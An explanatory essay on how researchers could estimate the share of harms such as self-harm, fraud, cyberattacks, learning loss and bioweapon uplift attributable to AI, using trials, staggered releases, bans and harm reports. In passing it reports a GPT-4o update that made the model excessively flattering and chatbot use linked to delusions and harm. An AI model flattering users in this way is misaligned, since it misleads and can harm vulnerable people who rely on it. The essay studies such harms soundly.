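The first team to use the method studied Europe's 2003 heatwave. According to Carbon Brief, a climate news site, the team ran a climate model with and without human influence and counted how often the summer temperature crossed a threshold. The team concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk, which makes the FAR at least 50%.

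The National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (2016) gives the example of the 2010 heatwave in Russia, which warming turned from a once-in-99-years event into a once-in-33-years one. The FAR is therefore 1 − 33/99, or 67%. One team of researchers had called the heatwave largely natural, while another had found a significant human influence. Both could be right, because warming added only a little to the temperature but made a heatwave that extreme much more likely. AI could likewise add little to the size of most frauds and still make very large ones much more common.

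The fraction applies most clearly to a class of events, such as all heatwaves of at least a given severity, rather than to the damage from one event. Perkins-Kirkpatrick, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *On the attribution of the impacts of extreme weather events*, examined 26 July 2006, when heat killed about 60 people in London. They attributed 46–67% of days at least that hot to climate change, but only 37–50% of days with at least 60 heat deaths. Neither range is the share of those 60 deaths that warming caused. To estimate that share, researchers need to compare equally rare days in climates with and without warming. For example, if a once-in-50-years heatwave kills 200 people with warming and 100 without it, warming has added 100 deaths.

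If AI doubled the number of cyberattacks that close a hospital, half of those attacks would be due to AI, but not necessarily half of the harm to patients.

Attributable fractions for different causes can also add up to more than 100%. If a break-in requires both an AI agent and a badly configured server, removing either would prevent it, so each has an attributable fraction of 100%. Similarly, when AI's attributable fraction is 30%, other causes can still account for more than 70%.

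Researchers who study AI can use the same formula as climate scientists, but they can't obtain P0 in the same way. Climate models use the physics of the atmosphere and oceans, and scientists can run them hundreds of times with human influence removed. No comparable equations describe how people behave. To simulate a world without chatbots, a researcher would need to know whether a lonely teenager would have talked to a friend, posted on a forum or told nobody. Data from the years before ChatGPT are a poor substitute for a simulation, because the pandemic, the economy and record-keeping also affect the figures. Researchers therefore have to estimate P0 from people who had less access to AI or got it at a different time.

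### Randomised trials

A trial provides the cleanest comparison because participants don't choose their group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which participants either chatted with Replika, a popular AI companion, or played word games. After three weeks, the trial found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships among its 183 participants, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

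*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was less reassuring. It analysed social media posts by people who had chosen to use Replika and found more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, along with more expression of grief and more focus on other people. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the trial. People may start using Replika because they are getting lonelier, or Replika may mainly harm people who seek out a companion and use it for longer than three weeks.

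Trials are also far too small to measure rare deaths. At nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, only about one in a thousand trials like the Replika one would include a suicide by chance. Researchers would need to follow about 1.75 billion people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% increase in the suicide rate at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a doubling would require about 260,000 people in each group, and no ethics board would approve a trial that might double the risk of suicide.

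Researchers can instead run experiments that vary the AI itself and measure milder outcomes. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants talked to versions of a model that were relationship-seeking to different degrees. Some had a single session and others had daily sessions for four weeks. All completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing and loneliness. But comparing versions can't show how users would have fared without a chatbot.

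Trials have already found harm to learning. In one described by PsyPost, high-school students with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 48% higher on practice maths problems than students who never had AI, but then 17% lower on an exam taken without the chatbot. Students who used a version designed to guide them did about as well on the exam as those without AI. The harm therefore depended on the product's design, and testing only the practice problems would have missed it.

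### What the novice biology trial measured

Other trials measure whether AI makes people more capable of causing harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with no safety classifiers to block answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

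Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.759). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

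So few people finished that, by Hong and colleagues' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Using the formula for the attributable fraction, this estimate implies that about 30% of the AI group's successes would not have happened without AI, with a range from zero to 62%.

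Even a precise estimate would measure how much AI adds to people's ability, not how much harm it causes. The number of people AI helps to make a biological weapon also depends on how many try, whether they can get the materials and whether anyone stops them. This trial supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. It also tested only beginners, and a trained biologist might be much better at spotting a model's mistakes.

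Results like these become outdated quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models before the eight-week trial ended, and Hong and colleagues published six months after it ended. By late 2026, much more capable models had replaced the ones they tested. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

### Staggered releases, bans and outages

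Companies and governments sometimes create a comparison by accident. The petition website Change.org released its AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before releasing it in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared how petitions changed in those three countries with how they changed in Australia, a method called difference-in-differences. AI wrote more than half of the petitions by people who had access to the tool, and the style of petitions changed, but their success did not.

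The study compared everyone who had access with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used the tool. This avoids the error that arises when users differ from non-users. Trends in the two groups also ran parallel again once Australia had the tool, which is reassuring.

The invented figures below show how the same method could produce an attributable fraction. An AI companion app reaches Canada six months before Australia, and researchers count hospital visits for self-harm per 100,000 teenagers.

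| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, with the app | 400 | 440 | +40 |
| Australia, without the app | 300 | 315 | +15 |

If visits in Canada would also have risen by 15 without the app, the rate would have been 415, and the app accounts for 25 of the 440 visits, or 5.7%. But visits in Australia rose by 5%, and the same percentage rise in Canada would have taken the rate to 420, so the app would account for 4.5%. The estimate depends on whether we assume that the two countries would have had the same absolute rise or the same percentage rise. Longer records from before the release could help to check which assumption fits better.

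This assumption is harder to defend when people choose when to start using AI. A study of more than 25,000 Chinese secondary-school students compared those who had started with those who had not yet done so. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* reports that homework scores rose by 18%, while monthly exam results fell by 20% and results in two entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%. The Decoder points out that the students themselves supplied the starting dates, and that the method assumes both groups would have developed similarly without AI. If students turned to AI because they were already falling behind, some of the fall attributed to AI would have had other causes.

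A more specific prediction can help rule out such explanations. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, in which students' behaviour changed only on problems that are easy to hand to AI. The changes disappeared when somebody supervised the students. A general decline in motivation or ability would probably have affected other problems too.

Bans and outages let researchers measure what changes when people lose access to AI. *Beyond Code* (2025) argues that a sudden loss of access gives better evidence of cause than gradual adoption, because users don't choose when it happens. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023 over privacy concerns. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that the ban made financial forecasts less accurate and widened the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell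 shares. Another study, summarised in *Beyond Code*, found that the ban had no significant overall effect on Italian programmers' output, but that less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT.

Four weeks is too short to detect a small change in a rare harm. A country of 60 million people with nine suicides per 100,000 a year would have about 414 suicides in four weeks. Chance alone would typically move that number by 20, while a 1% effect would move it by four. People who lose a chatbot they rely on may also react differently from people who never had one.

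A newer restriction could provide evidence over a longer period. In October 2025, Character.AI, a platform for chatting with virtual characters, announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, Fortune, 2025). Researchers could compare hospital visits for self-harm among 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds before and after that date. But if teenagers lied about their age or moved to another chatbot, a real effect would look smaller than it was.

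### Finding excess harm in reports

Health agencies look for side effects that trials were too small to detect by collecting reports and checking whether some groups appear too often. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose doing the same for AI and other systems. Suppose teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users but 40% of the people who report a particular harm. They appear four times as often as expected, either because the chatbot harms them more or because they are more willing to report it. If a harm to a teenager is at most b times as likely to produce a report as a harm to the average user, then

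relative risk for the group ≥ (share of reports ÷ share of users) ÷ b

If b is 2, teenagers' risk is at least twice the average. The calculation needs an assumption about b, but it doesn't require knowing how many harms go unreported. Dai and colleagues repeat the test after each new report and set the alarm threshold high enough to account for testing many groups many times.

When applied to American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination, the method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test. It would have raised an alarm between late February and late April 2021. However, the researchers ran it in retrospect, when they already knew which side effect to look for.

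A second test used real data on mortgage refusals but simulated reports, and the groups it flagged generally had a higher risk of unfair refusal. In one version, the average number of reports needed rose from 638 to more than 16,000 when Dai and colleagues raised the required over-representation from 1.2 to 1.8.

Reports of harm involving AI exist, but figures for the share of use usually don't. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports and found that the onset of harm clustered between April and September 2025. The paper notes that this may only reflect growing use. But April 2025 was also when OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and when ChatGPT gained a memory of past conversations.

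If OpenAI published each version's share of conversations, researchers could test the first explanation against the others. A version with 20% of conversations and 50% of reports would have 2.5 times its proportionate share of reports. Even if harms from that version were 1.5 times as likely to be reported, its risk would be at least 1.67 times the average.

The method would still not give the share of harm due to AI, because it compares users with other users. If every version of the chatbot raised the risk equally, the method would find no difference. It also can't separate the chatbot's effect from a risk that was already higher in some groups. Teenagers, for example, might be over-represented only because they harm themselves more often than adults.

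Most reporting systems aren't ready for even this limited use. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) criticizes many of them for handling each report separately and never combining them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends starting with a small set of tightly defined harms, which would make reports more consistent and easier to compare.

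### Harms that researchers could measure now

Fraud, self-harm, cyberattacks and job loss all happen often enough for these methods to be useful, but each lacks important data.

| Harm | A possible comparison | Missing data |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Losses before and after an AI company bans a large group of fraudsters | Whether the fraudster used AI, and losses that victims never report |
| Self-harm | Hospital visits among users who get a new safeguard earlier or later | A link between health records and chatbot use |
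| Cyberattacks | Attacks on the same monitored networks before and after a model's release or an outage | The attackers' tools, and attacks that nobody detected |
| Job loss | Employment in similar companies that adopt AI at different times | Which tasks companies give to AI, and why they cut jobs |

In fraud and cyberattacks, offenders use the AI, often from a different country than their victims. Comparing countries where an AI system was released at different times would therefore reveal little about its effect on victims in those countries. AI also helps banks and security teams stop attacks, so losses could stay level while both attackers and defenders became more capable.

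Comparing companies can also mislead when one firm's use of AI affects jobs at another. Suppose a firm that adopts AI keeps all 100 of its staff and takes customers from a rival without AI, which then cuts its staff from 100 to 80. Comparing the two would suggest that AI saved 20 jobs, although the firms together lost 20. Researchers would need to study whole industries or local job markets to avoid this error.

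Self-harm may be the easiest of the four to study well. The WHO suggests there may be more than 20 suicide attempts for every death. Counting attempts instead of deaths would reduce the number of people needed in each group to detect a 1% change from 1.75 billion to about 90 million. A company with 500 million users could run a trial that large by randomly choosing who gets a new safeguard first, although it would need users' consent and a secure way to match accounts with hospital records. Abraham and colleagues also want to check incident data against administrative records. Such a trial would show how many attempts a safer design could prevent, but it would not measure the effect of chatbots as a whole.
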